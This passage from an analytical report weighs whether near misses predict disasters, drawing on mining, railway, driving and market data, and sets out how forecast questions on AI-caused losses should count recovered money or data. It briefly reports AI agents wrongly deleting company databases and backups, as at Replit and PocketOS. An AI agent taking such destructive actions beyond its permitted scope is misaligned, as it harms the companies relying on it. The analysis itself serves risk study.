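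Evidence from real hurricanes is weaker. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 871 Florida residents as the storm approached in 2019, and of 255 of them again several months after it missed the state. They were less worried about flooding the second time. But almost anyone would worry less once a hurricane has gone, and the survey did not measure their worry before the storm formed, so it can't show that the near miss left them too relaxed. An article by Dillon on PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, mentions a 1998 hurricane study that found no "cry wolf" effect.

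Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of what they had expected. In a study reported in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, participants predicted how three flights would end. Ten days later they learned the outcomes and tried to recall their predictions, and they tended to overestimate the probability they had given to what actually happened. A company can avoid some of this distortion by giving raters a description that stops just before the recovery and asking them to score the potential severity before they learn what happened.

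### Recoveries as examples of success

This report has so far treated a recovery as part of a failure. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, argues in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that safety work should start from what goes right. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, it goes right the other 9,999 times, and traditional safety work studies only the one failure. He thinks things go right because people keep adjusting what they do to conditions that no procedure fully anticipates, though the same adjustments occasionally produce an accident. He therefore considers an organisation safe if it can succeed under varying conditions, and would improve it by studying how ordinary work succeeds, including how people notice trouble and recover from it.

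On this view, the 40 fully reversed actions in the example log are the most useful entries. An investigator would ask how staff noticed each one, what resources they had available, and which informal habits made the recovery possible. Comparing the 40 with the ten that did lasting harm might show, for instance, that full recoveries happened when the person who noticed the deletion could restore the data without asking for permission. An investigator who studied only the ten would probably miss this.

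Some hospital researchers take a middle position and treat a near miss as both a failure and a successful catch. Gaskell's *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes this work, which comes from Harvard Business School.

The main objection is that skilful recoveries can hide a weakness that somebody ought to fix. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how skilled US pilots nearly lost control of their aircraft in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. They reported this to a confidential safety system. The reports showed that the prescribed distance had failed as a safeguard and that the pilots had recovered through skill. But the reports never reached the officials who could have changed the rule, and nobody acted until several accidents had happened. Tamuz also found that hospital pharmacists caught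 prescribing errors by phoning the doctor but never told the people who trained the doctors about the pattern, so the errors may well have continued.

Hollnagel could fairly reply that anyone studying how pilots coped behind a 757 would have noticed how much depended on their skill. The two approaches differ more in what they aim for than in what they would record. A traditional safety manager wants fewer recoveries because each one starts with a failure, while Hollnagel wants people to be good at recovering. His argument is useful for estimating risk because β is a count of successes.

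### When only survivors keep records

A count of recoveries is misleading if a failed recovery would have destroyed the record. Suppose 1,000 companies each suffer ten serious deletions, and a company that can't recover from one goes out of business. If recovery fails 5% of the time, about 600 companies survive, and all their logs show ten recoveries out of ten. If it fails 20% of the time, about 107 survive, and their logs show the same thing. In the first case, an analyst who collected the surviving logs would have about 6,000 recoveries and no failures. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the failure rate, a hundred times lower than the true figure. To avoid this error, the analyst would have to start with a list of all 1,000 companies and find out what happened to the missing ones.

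Nobody can do that for nuclear war. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) collected cases in which countries nearly used nuclear weapons. They note that many people, particularly in nuclear-armed countries, see the decades since 1945 as a success. Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chairs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, complains that after each false alarm people reassure themselves with the diligence and good luck of the Cold War. The formula can seem to support that confidence, since many near misses and no war could mean that the safeguards are excellent.

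The objection is that people might not be around to study the record if the safeguards had failed. If ten crises each carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, all ten would end peacefully 90% of the time. If each carried a 30% chance, all ten would end peacefully 2.8% of the time, so a peaceful record favours the lower risk by 32 to 1. But if there were only a one in ten chance that anyone would keep such records after a nuclear war, 99% of the histories that leave a record would be peaceful at the lower risk and 23% at the higher. A peaceful record would then favour the lower risk by only about 4 to 1. If a war left nobody alive, every record would be peaceful at either risk and so would favour neither.

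People disagree about whether to make this correction. Supporters argue that a peaceful record is no surprise, because nobody could be around to read any other kind. Opponents answer that the existence of readers is evidence that the risk was low, so the 32 to 1 should stand. The example of the companies doesn't settle the dispute, because an analyst picked the surviving companies from a larger group, whereas nobody picked the world's history from a group of histories. The details of each crisis are more useful than the number of peaceful endings, since a case like Goldsboro shows how little was left to prevent an explosion.

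The US military has long said that it has had no more than 32 accidental launches, detonations, thefts and losses of nuclear weapons. The journalist Eric Schlosser says this list contains errors and leaves out key events (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Each omitted near miss leaves out both a failure and a safeguard that worked, so the list could make the weapons look either safer or more dangerous than they are.

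## Whether small and reversed failures predict large ones

Since the 1930s, many safety managers have assumed a rough ratio between small accidents and large ones, as the safety professionals Sandman describes do for near explosions. Many people now reason the same way about software and expect a large failure to follow if small or reversed ones become more common.

The strong claim is that a rise in minor events, relative to exposure, precedes and helps predict a rise in severe ones. If so, adding the number of minor events to a forecast based on exposure and the past rate of severe events should make it more accurate. A measure that passes this test is a *leading indicator*. The weaker claim is that minor events reveal faults worth fixing, and a single event can be enough to prove it. Once PocketOS knew that a stray token could delete a database and its backups, it had a reason to act whether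 or not such deletions were becoming more common.

Fixing the faults that near misses reveal can hide evidence that near misses predict disasters. A company that repairs every such fault may have many near misses and few disasters, so its records will show little connection between the two even though the warnings were real.

### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Frank Bird later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For every serious injury, he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) reports that both men concluded companies should work on the small events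 as well as the serious ones.

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that the safety writer Fred Manuele pointed out that the original files no longer exist and that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. These problems matter less than they seem because other researchers have also found triangles, though with very different proportions. One German version has 70,000 near accidents for each death. Small events outnumber large ones in almost any record, including the example log.

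The larger problem is that a triangle shows how many events of each kind happened, not whether they rise and fall together. In this invented example, a company's agents have two kinds of minor failure:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small wrong payments, which never lead to a total loss | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong deletions, one in 30 of which leads to a total loss | 30 | 60 |
| All minor failures | 330 | 210 |
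| Expected total losses | 1 | 2 |

The first year matches Heinrich's total of 330 accidents for each major one. In the second year, minor failures fall by 36% while the expected number of disasters doubles, so a manager who watched only the total would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which his co-authors completed after his death, makes a similar point with real injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost none of the milder injuries. The edition also reports that over 40 years in the US, the injury rate fell by 80% and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. The co-authors considered this only partial support for the triangle, whereas Wright thinks it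 supports a connection. But factories became safer in many ways over those decades, so both rates could have fallen without either predicting the other.

### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

Near misses could warn of accidents if both have the same causes. Heinrich thought they did. He assigned one cause to each of 50,000 accidents, apparently by himself, and found the causes in similar proportions among accidents with major, minor and no injuries.

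Wright reviewed later tests and found that most had not compared causes. One compared what 7,131 injured employees were doing when they were hurt. They were handling materials in 26% of major injuries and 21% of minor ones, but that doesn't explain why the injuries happened.

For her own test, Wright sorted 240 incidents from one UK train company into three groups: those that killed or injured someone, those that only caused damage, and near misses. She coded 750 causes using a list of 21 types, then compared each type's share of the causes in each group. Only three types differed significantly: errors from lack of knowledge, and problems with training and with procedures. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents and near misses at one UK company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and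 van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses on Dutch railways. SPAD stands for "signal passed at danger", meaning that a train went through a red signal.

The UK result gives qualified support, because Wright had far fewer serious incidents than near misses and her test could have missed real differences. Investigators had also studied the serious accidents in more depth, while many of the near misses came from drivers' voluntary reports. She compared shares rather than raw numbers to reduce the effect of this difference.

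Even if near misses and accidents had identical causes, near misses would not necessarily be a leading indicator of accidents. A train driver may pass two red signals for the same reason, but a collision is possible only where another train can cross the track. If a railway doubles its traffic at a junction, collisions could become more likely even if drivers pass red signals no more often. Shared causes mainly support the weaker claim that someone who reads only near-miss reports will still learn about most of the causes of accidents.

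### Near-crashes on the road

Driving studies count near-crashes directly instead of waiting for people to report them. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers continuously with video and sensors. A near-crash was an event in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

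| | Crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 68 | 760 |
| Average number of contributing factors | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| Driver reacted before the end | 66% | 95% |
| Driver reacted, in conflicts with the vehicle ahead | 36% | 100% |

Contributing factors include drowsiness, icy roads and flat tyres, and every factor that appeared in crashes also appeared in near-crashes. Each additional near-crash per driver was associated with 1.23 times as many crashes, so a driver with ten more near-crashes than another would have about eight times as many crashes.

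This is good evidence that some drivers have both more crashes and more near-crashes than others. Guo and colleagues compared totals from the same study, so their result doesn't show that a rise in near-crashes comes before a rise in crashes. They also counted any measurable contact as a crash, however gentle, so the result is weak evidence about deaths.

The main difference between the two kinds of event, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that most drivers in near-crashes reacted, while a third of those in crashes did not. Near-crashes therefore show how dangerous situations begin, but much less about how often the last safeguard, the driver's reaction, fails. This may be why every risk factor Guo and colleagues examined looked less dangerous when they combined near-crashes with crashes than when they used crashes alone. A driver who looks at a phone, for example, is more likely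 to get into a dangerous situation and less likely to react in time, and near-crashes mostly reflect the first effect.

Later work on near-crashes is divided. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme-value methods to the same 100 cars and found a severe mismatch between crashes into the car ahead and near-crashes of the same kind. The way researchers select near-crashes can introduce this kind of bias. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes for events of high and moderate severity. An analyst using near-crashes should therefore check each type of crash separately.

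### Near misses and deaths in mines

Data from US mines come closest to a direct test, because the law requires mines to report certain near misses and researchers can follow each mine from year to year. These near misses are serious events that by chance hurt nobody, such as roof falls, gas explosions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, studied 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. There were 413 occasions on which a mine had at least one death in a year. For each type of minor event, they fitted this model:

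logit P(fatal event in year *t*) = B₀ + B₁ × (minor events in year *t* − 1) + B₂ × log(hours worked in year *t*)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and e^B₁ is the odds ratio, the factor by which one more minor event multiplies the odds of a death the following year. For rare events, the odds nearly equal the probability. Yorio and Moore's earlier *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* covered 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and also adjusted for the other types of event.

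| One more of these in the previous year | Odds ratio, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio, 2006–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1.37 | not significant |
| Injury with days lost or restricted work | not significant | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | not significant | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Only near misses had a significant effect in both studies, and the two share seven years of data, so they are not fully independent.

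The effect is also small. If a mine has a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal event next year, ten additional near misses would raise that chance to about 1 in 370. A manager would be right to pay attention to the increase, but most mines with that many additional near misses would have no deaths that year.

Much of the apparent effect comes from mine size, because larger mines have more near misses, injuries and deaths. Before Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and other events, each near miss was associated with 8% higher odds of a death, and each disabling injury with odds 6.6 times as high. A plot of a company's total near misses against its total accidents will show a similar connection, mostly because both rise as the company grows.

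The strong claim has two further problems. First, the models compare mines with one another as well as with their own past. A mine that is dangerous every year has more near misses and more deaths, so it contributes to the result even if its near misses never rise. Second, reported near misses rose 67% in the year after a death, but injuries did not rise significantly. Yorio and colleagues attribute this to greater awareness of the importance of reporting. The near-miss count therefore partly measures how attentive people are.

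### The Texas City explosion and the replies

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The site had good injury figures beforehand. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event" (quoted in Yorio and colleagues). It advised regulators not to rely on those rates when choosing which sites to inspect.

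Surprises like Texas City have happened elsewhere. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes industries that judge safety by how few minor injuries they have and are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents. Wright cites a 1993 study led by Tinline that found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and leaks at chemical plants, either within or between companies. At a Dutch chemical plant, nearly all lost-time injuries happened during activities like walking around the site or using the stairs, so an injury count at a plant like that mostly measures how often people trip.

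Most minor events could not have turned into disasters, but the share that could have is hard to estimate. UK railway staff rated a third of the near misses they reported as potentially fatal. Wright suspects that some staff exaggerated so that managers would take their reports seriously, and that others imagined every possible failure happening at once.

In some industries the relationship is even inverse. Yorio and colleagues cite studies in construction and aviation in which fewer reported injuries or incidents went with more deaths, and another study that found the same pattern across most US states. One explanation is pressure to report good figures, because people who hide small injuries also hide the dangers that caused them. An airline whose pilots report everything may therefore record more incidents than a rival and still be safer.

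Defenders of the claim reply that these studies mix unrelated hazards. Yorio and colleagues cite Bellamy's 2015 analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, which found that frequent minor events provide information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whose work Wright discusses, similarly proposed a separate triangle for each type of event. His proposal is close to Heinrich's original ratio, which described accidents of the same kind involving the same person, while Bird's broader ratio combined accidents of all kinds.

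The Texas City explosion supports this reply. The Chemical Safety Board found that the vent stack involved had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents. Those releases, rather than BP's injury rate, were the relevant series of smaller events. They may not have been enough to forecast the explosion, but they were more than enough to justify replacing the stack.

A narrower indicator is harder to interpret because it counts fewer events. A plant has far fewer vapour releases than minor injuries, and a rise from two releases to four a year could easily be chance. Minor injuries that could never have led to a disaster may also still be worth investigating, even if they don't predict anything. Yorio and colleagues argue that these investigations give an organisation practice in responding and show workers that managers take safety seriously.

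### Very short crashes in financial markets

Markets avoid one of these problems because exchanges record every trade, so nobody has to decide whether to report it. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from January 2006 to early 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. To count, a price had to move in one direction at least ten times in a row and change by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day. Shares in large banks had the most, which they took as a hint that these crashes and spikes were connected to the 2008 financial crisis.

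The crisis could easily have caused the short crashes, rather than the other way around. Bank shares moved sharply in those years because investors feared losses on mortgages, and a fixed threshold of 0.8% catches more events in a share that is moving a lot. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes crashes of this kind mainly to market rules and to orders that sweep through several exchanges at once, neither of which explains why banks ran out of money. There was also only one crisis, and to show that short crashes predict crises, researchers would need several, as well as quiet periods in which short crashes stayed rare.

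If short crashes were building towards a collapse, later ones should be larger or slower to recover. The record since the crash of May 2010 doesn't show this. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a 6% overnight fall in the British pound in 2016, which analysts attributed to algorithmic trading, and a 60% jump in the share price of Lyft, a taxi-app company, in 2024, after a typing error in its earnings report led trading programs to buy. The first affected one currency and the second a single share, and Lyft's price fell back once people noticed the error.

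Trading limits may have contained some crashes. After 2010, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far. There were nearly 1,300 of these pauses on 24 August 2015. Extreme prices soon disappeared, but the pauses also made it harder to value funds that held the paused shares, so it is unclear how much they helped. The pauses can't have caused the recovery in Lyft's shares, because they don't apply after normal trading hours.

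New limits also make any earlier ratio of small crashes to large ones less reliable. If a pause now stops nine out of ten falls that would once have spread, the same number of small crashes implies a tenth of the earlier risk of a large one. An analyst should start a new data series whenever the rules change.

Frazier's own warning relies more on a shared cause than on a count of crashes. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, feared that many firms would come to depend on the same AI model or data supplier and would all sell at once. The economist Tyler Cowen instead expects the number of models to grow and trading strategies to become more varied. Counting the short crashes in which several firms' programs reacted the same way to the same wrong input would be more useful here than counting all short crashes, which won't settle the disagreement.

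### AI agents and self-driving cars

Incidents involving AI agents provide plenty of evidence for the weaker claim. A company that learned from the Replit deletion would have moved its backups out of its agents' reach, which was also the right precaution against the later deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere.

The public records cannot test the stronger claim. The registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues has 92 failures that happened without an attacker, and only five of them caused no actual harm, compared with 300 out of 330 in Heinrich's triangle. Agents presumably have many more harmless failures than harmful ones, as the example log does, but outsiders rarely hear about the harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or trends in risk. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

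Tests could create near misses on purpose, but they have to cover the kinds of failure we want to predict. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case begins with an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's response. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

Incident counts also depend on how incidents are defined and detected. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a company improves its monitors, its incident count may rise even though its agents behave as before.

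A proper test would need many companies with comparable logs. Suppose companies in one group have one total loss each per year, as in the example log, and companies in a second group have twice as many harmful attempts and twice as many total losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 70 total losses across both groups, which means following about 23 companies in each group for a year. A regulator or an insurer could do that. To test whether a rise in attempts comes before a rise in total losses, researchers would also have to follow the same companies for several years, while the companies kept replacing their models.

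Operators of self-driving cars could repeat the 100-Car study with much better data and on a far larger scale, because the cars record their surroundings continuously. But the 2021 federal order that made US companies report crashes did not cover near-crashes, so outsiders can't do the same from those reports.

The results for human drivers may not apply to self-driving cars. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake hard, so if the pedestrian steps clear without noticing the danger, a search for sudden manoeuvres would find nothing. A cautious car that brakes early and gently would also have few near-crashes, so a low count could reflect either caution or missed hazards. A software update can suddenly change both behaviours. Operators should measure how close other road users came, as well as how hard the car braked, and report each software version separately.

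### Four questions to ask of an indicator

Before treating a class of minor events as a warning of a particular severe event, an analyst should ask:

1. **Same cause:** Could the fault behind the minor event also start the severe one?
2. **Same safeguards:** Do the same safeguards stand between the fault and the harm, and have they stayed the same over the period?
3. **Same scale:** Does the minor event involve enough energy, money or access to cause the severe one? A fall on the stairs can't release a tank of fuel, and an agent that can edit one file can't delete a company's backups.
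4. **Stable reporting:** Would the count stay the same if the system behaved the same but people paid more attention?

| Minor event and severe event | Cause | Safeguards | Scale | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and cuts; refinery explosion | no | no | no | often unstable |
| Vapour releases; refinery explosion | yes | mostly | yes | stable if sensors record them |
| Mine roof falls without injury; fatal roof falls | yes | mostly | yes | rises after a death |
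| Very short share crashes; banking crisis | doubtful | no | no | stable |
| Blocked deletions by an agent; total loss of data | often | depends on the backups | depends on the agent's access | stable if logging is automatic |

A "no" on cause or scale rules the indicator out. If safeguards have changed or reporting is unstable, the analyst can sometimes fix the problem by starting a new series or counting only machine-recorded events. Four positive answers make an indicator plausible, but the analyst still has to check whether it improves forecasts for years that were not used to choose it.

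In the example log, this means dividing the 400 blocked actions into groups. Suppose 60 of them were attempts to delete data with a token that could also reach the backups. Those 60 pass the test for total loss of data, while a blocked payment of $50 does not. If the 60 became 120 next year, with the number of tasks, the block and the logging unchanged, the company should roughly double its estimate of total losses by that route, even if the total number of blocked actions fell from 400 to 300. It should also remove the token's access to the backups, after which the old ratio would no longer apply.

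## Writing forecast questions that say how recovered losses count

An analyst who doubles an estimate of total losses has made a forecast, and someone must later decide whether it came true. On forecasting websites, each question names an event and a deadline, and people give their probabilities. After the deadline, someone *resolves* the question by declaring the answer under published rules. If those rules don't cover recovered money or data, two forecasters can agree about everything that will happen and still give very different probabilities.

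### How existing questions treat losses that did not last

Manifold is a website where anyone can write a question and users bet play money on the answer, so the price serves as a probability. Its market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covers single events that cause $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, counting each death as $10 million. In autumn 2025 the price was 25% for such an event by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

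The rules exclude a "zero-sum temporary market crash that soon recovers" and give the crash of May 2010 as an example. Yet they count a significant outage of a service like Gmail, and outages nearly always end. The difference is defensible, since a crash mostly moves money between traders, while users lose time in an outage and nobody gains it. But the rules don't define "soon", and they don't cover other reversed losses. Suppose an AI payment system sends $2 billion to the wrong accounts and gets it all back in ten days. Some traders will have assumed when pricing the question that such an event would resolve it as Yes, while others will have assumed No.

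Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which traded at 25% in spring 2026, has nearly the opposite rule. It covers damage of over $100 million in 2026, including "economic harm from market disruptions", and does not require the harm to last. If a malfunctioning AI agent set off a flash crash, this market could therefore resolve Yes and the first one No. Its resolution sources include the AI Incident Database, whose trillion-dollar figure for the 2010 crash is hundreds of times what sellers probably lost.

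Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026*, priced at 21%, covers only companies worth over $10 billion. The harm can be damage with a clear value above $1 billion, bankruptcy, or a fall of at least 50% from the company's lowest market value earlier in the year. The question writer's example is an agent that "irrecoverably" deletes an important database, so the writer presumably had lasting losses in mind. But the market-value rule has no minimum duration, so a large enough fall would seem to count even if the share price recovered the same day.

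The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) has the clearest rules on duration. An outage had to last at least two hours to count, unless the attack met another threshold, such as losses above $1 million. The question excluded near misses, because attacks blocked in time did not count, but it included outages of two hours or more even if engineers later restored service. The final forecast from 67 participants was 4%, and the question resolved No on 1 July 2026.

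### Thresholds in lives and in dollars

Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates without any betting. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question posted there, covered disasters before 2025 widely attributed to an AI cyberattack. Forecasters gave it 1%, and it resolved No. Metaculus lists two broader questions beside it, on events "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. In October 2025 the forecast was 80% for an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, and 40% for one with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Both questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters due to human negligence. "Economic damage" could mean a gross or a net loss, so nobody can tell how much of the 80% depends on losses that people would later reverse.

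The same ambiguity affects the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 35% among the public. The Institute's summary doesn't define "damages". Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and much of the damage from either could be temporary.

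How much the missing definition matters depends on how a question weighs money against lives. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which copies a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, treats a thousand deaths and a billion dollars as equal. The other questions imply much higher figures:

| Question | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
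| Carlini's question | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

A single airliner crash can kill 50 people, while very few accidents of any kind have cost $100 billion. The Institute's 62% therefore probably reflects mostly deaths, which nobody can reverse, and a different definition of damages might change it only slightly. The Metaculus forecast of 80% has a money threshold a hundred times lower, so it depends much more on how recovered losses count.

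We can't measure the size of that effect by comparing the two surveys. The Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplied by their 62% chance that it happens by 2050, that gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Metaculus users gave 40% for a larger event over about the same period, even though any event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage would also pass the Institute's thresholds. The two groups must disagree about something else, perhaps what counts as caused by AI or how dangerous AI is. Measuring the effect of the recovery rule requires asking the same people two questions that differ only in that rule.

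### Whether the DeepSeek sell-off was damage

On 27 January 2025, investors sold technology shares because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, about $600 billion, and that Broadcom fell by over 19%. Quartz put the fall across all markets at roughly $1 trillion.

In an online discussion of AI disaster questions, one reader asked whether the sell-off would count. The compiler of the questions replied that most of them explicitly ruled it out, but two did not. One of those two asked about a disaster that kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage before 2070, and the sell-off was close to the dollar threshold. The compiler thought the writers of both questions had meant something AI causes more directly.

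That is surely what they meant, and the sell-off is a poor example of damage in any case. Investors sold because they had changed their minds about what Nvidia would earn, not because DeepSeek's model had malfunctioned or destroyed anything. Nvidia's shares were up 2% in trading before the market opened the next morning, recovering about $58 billion, or a tenth of the loss. A question that counts market value would therefore have to name the minute at which to read the price.

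But traders who lose money on a question will argue from its wording, whatever the writer meant. A writer can exclude such a sell-off by requiring a malfunction as the cause, as Metaculus does, or by not counting falls in share prices as losses. Doing both is safest, because a malfunction rule alone would still count a trillion-dollar fall that started with a faulty trading program and lasted ten minutes.

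### What the question writer has to settle

A question's title should say whether it counts gross losses or losses net of recoveries. Metaculus's checklist for approving questions includes whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the detailed rules. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on the betting site Kalshi about whether the US government would grant debt relief. The government granted it, but not through a law or an executive order, as the detailed rules required, so many traders lost money. A question titled "$1 billion in damage" could mislead forecasters in the same way if only its detailed rules say that recoveries are subtracted.

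**The date for measuring a net loss.** PocketOS's data loss appeared permanent after 30 hours, but the company later recovered everything, so its net loss depends on the date of measurement. The question writer can measure each loss a fixed number of days after it began, or measure all losses on the day the question closes. The fixed period is better because it allows the same recovery time for every loss. In the market on damage to major companies, traders must submit their evidence by the close on 31 December. A company that lost a database on 20 December would therefore have eleven days to restore it, while one that lost a database in March would have nine months.

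A forecast question has to say whether it counts falls in market value or realised losses, which are losses somebody took by selling or paying. If it counts realised losses, it also has to say whether to subtract the gains of whoever was on the other side. Sellers' losses in May 2010, roughly estimated at $1.1 billion, would pass a billion-dollar threshold before subtracting the buyers' gains but fall far below it afterwards.

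If a company spends $1.2 billion rebuilding its systems and recovers every record, its net loss is $1.2 billion if the forecast question counts restoration costs and zero if it doesn't. It is better to count them, because the company will never get that money back.

A forecast question needs to say whether related losses count as one event or many. The billion-dollar Manifold market rules out adding up separate incidents. The creator of another Manifold market, on 1,000 deaths blamed on AI before 2036, decided that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars do add up over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040* includes the continuing deaths from a single disaster, such as a poisoned atmosphere. For financial losses, the hard case is one flaw that causes 40 wrong payments of $30 million each. They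 form a single $1.2 billion event if losses are grouped by cause, but none reaches the threshold if each payment is counted separately.

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides how it resolves. The creator of the billion-dollar market promises not to bet on it and plans to cancel any year with only borderline events, which returns everyone's stake. One trader objected that this would also take back profits people had already made. Under Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025*, another trader complained that requiring "direct and unambiguous" proof would reveal more about the judge than about the incidents, and suggested using public incident databases. But those databases don't reliably record recoveries. A question about losses net of recoveries needs a judge who waits some months and prefers audited accounts, regulators' findings and court papers to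 the first news reports.

**If people dispute the recovery**, the banks' rule works here too, so only money received counts as recovered. Data counts as recovered only when the owner has confirmed that the restored copy is complete, and any part still in dispute counts as lost. This default makes a Yes slightly more likely. The opposite default would also be acceptable, because forecasters can allow for any rule they know about in advance. Without a rule, the parties may need an arbiter. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, from Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet on restaurants selling cultured meat that needed an arbiter five years later to determine what "regularly" selling something meant.

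### A five-year example

In this invented example, AI errors cause losses of $1 billion or more, before recoveries, at a constant rate of 0.30 events a year. In 80% of these events, the people affected recover enough within 30 days to bring the net loss below $1 billion. The events are independent of one another, and so are the recoveries. The forecast question uses each event's net loss on day 30.

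With a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is 1 − e^(−λ*T*):

- Gross: 1 − e^(−0.30 × 5) = 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%
- Net: 1 − e^(−0.30 × 0.20 × 5) = 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%

A forecaster might collect past billion-dollar losses from news reports, most of which appear before any recovery, and correctly calculate a rate of 0.30 a year. But answering 78% to the net question would be a bad mistake. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0 and lower scores are better. If the true chance is 26%, a forecast of 78% scores 0.46 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 from an uninformed forecast of 50%. A forecast of 26% scores 0.19 on average.

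A forecaster who notices the problem may overcorrect by multiplying 78% by the 20% of events that last, which gives 16%. That is too low because an average of 1.5 such events will happen in five years, and each is another chance of a lasting loss. The forecaster should instead multiply the rate of events by 20% and then calculate the probability. Multiplying the final probability would be right only if all recoveries succeeded or failed together, for instance because they all depended on one court ruling.

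The answer is also sensitive to the share of events that people recover, which is usually the least certain input:

| Share of events recovered within 30 days | Chance of at least one net event in five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 95% | 7% |

The 80% is a share of events. Recovering 80% of the money in every event would give a different result, because only losses that started above $5 billion would still exceed $1 billion. If one event in ten were that large, the net chance would be 14%.

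Measuring all losses on the closing date would raise the net chance, because losses from events in the last 30 days might not have been recovered yet. The increase is at most about 1.5 percentage points over five years. In a one-year question, the chance could rise from 6% to nearly 8%, an increase of nearly a third that comes only from when the losses are measured.

### One question in two versions

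A pair of questions can measure how much recovery forecasters expect. Here is a draft:

| | Gross version | Net version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will an AI error in 2027–2031 cause a loss of $1 billion or more before recoveries? | Will an AI error in 2027–2031 cause a loss of $1 billion or more that remains after 30 days? |
| Amount | Everything that people lose or spend because of the event in its first 30 days | The same, minus the money, property and data they get back by the end of day 30 |

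The other rules are identical in both versions:

1. An AI system took the action that caused the loss, and no authorised person had ordered that result.
2. Losses with the same technical cause are one event if they begin within seven days of the first.
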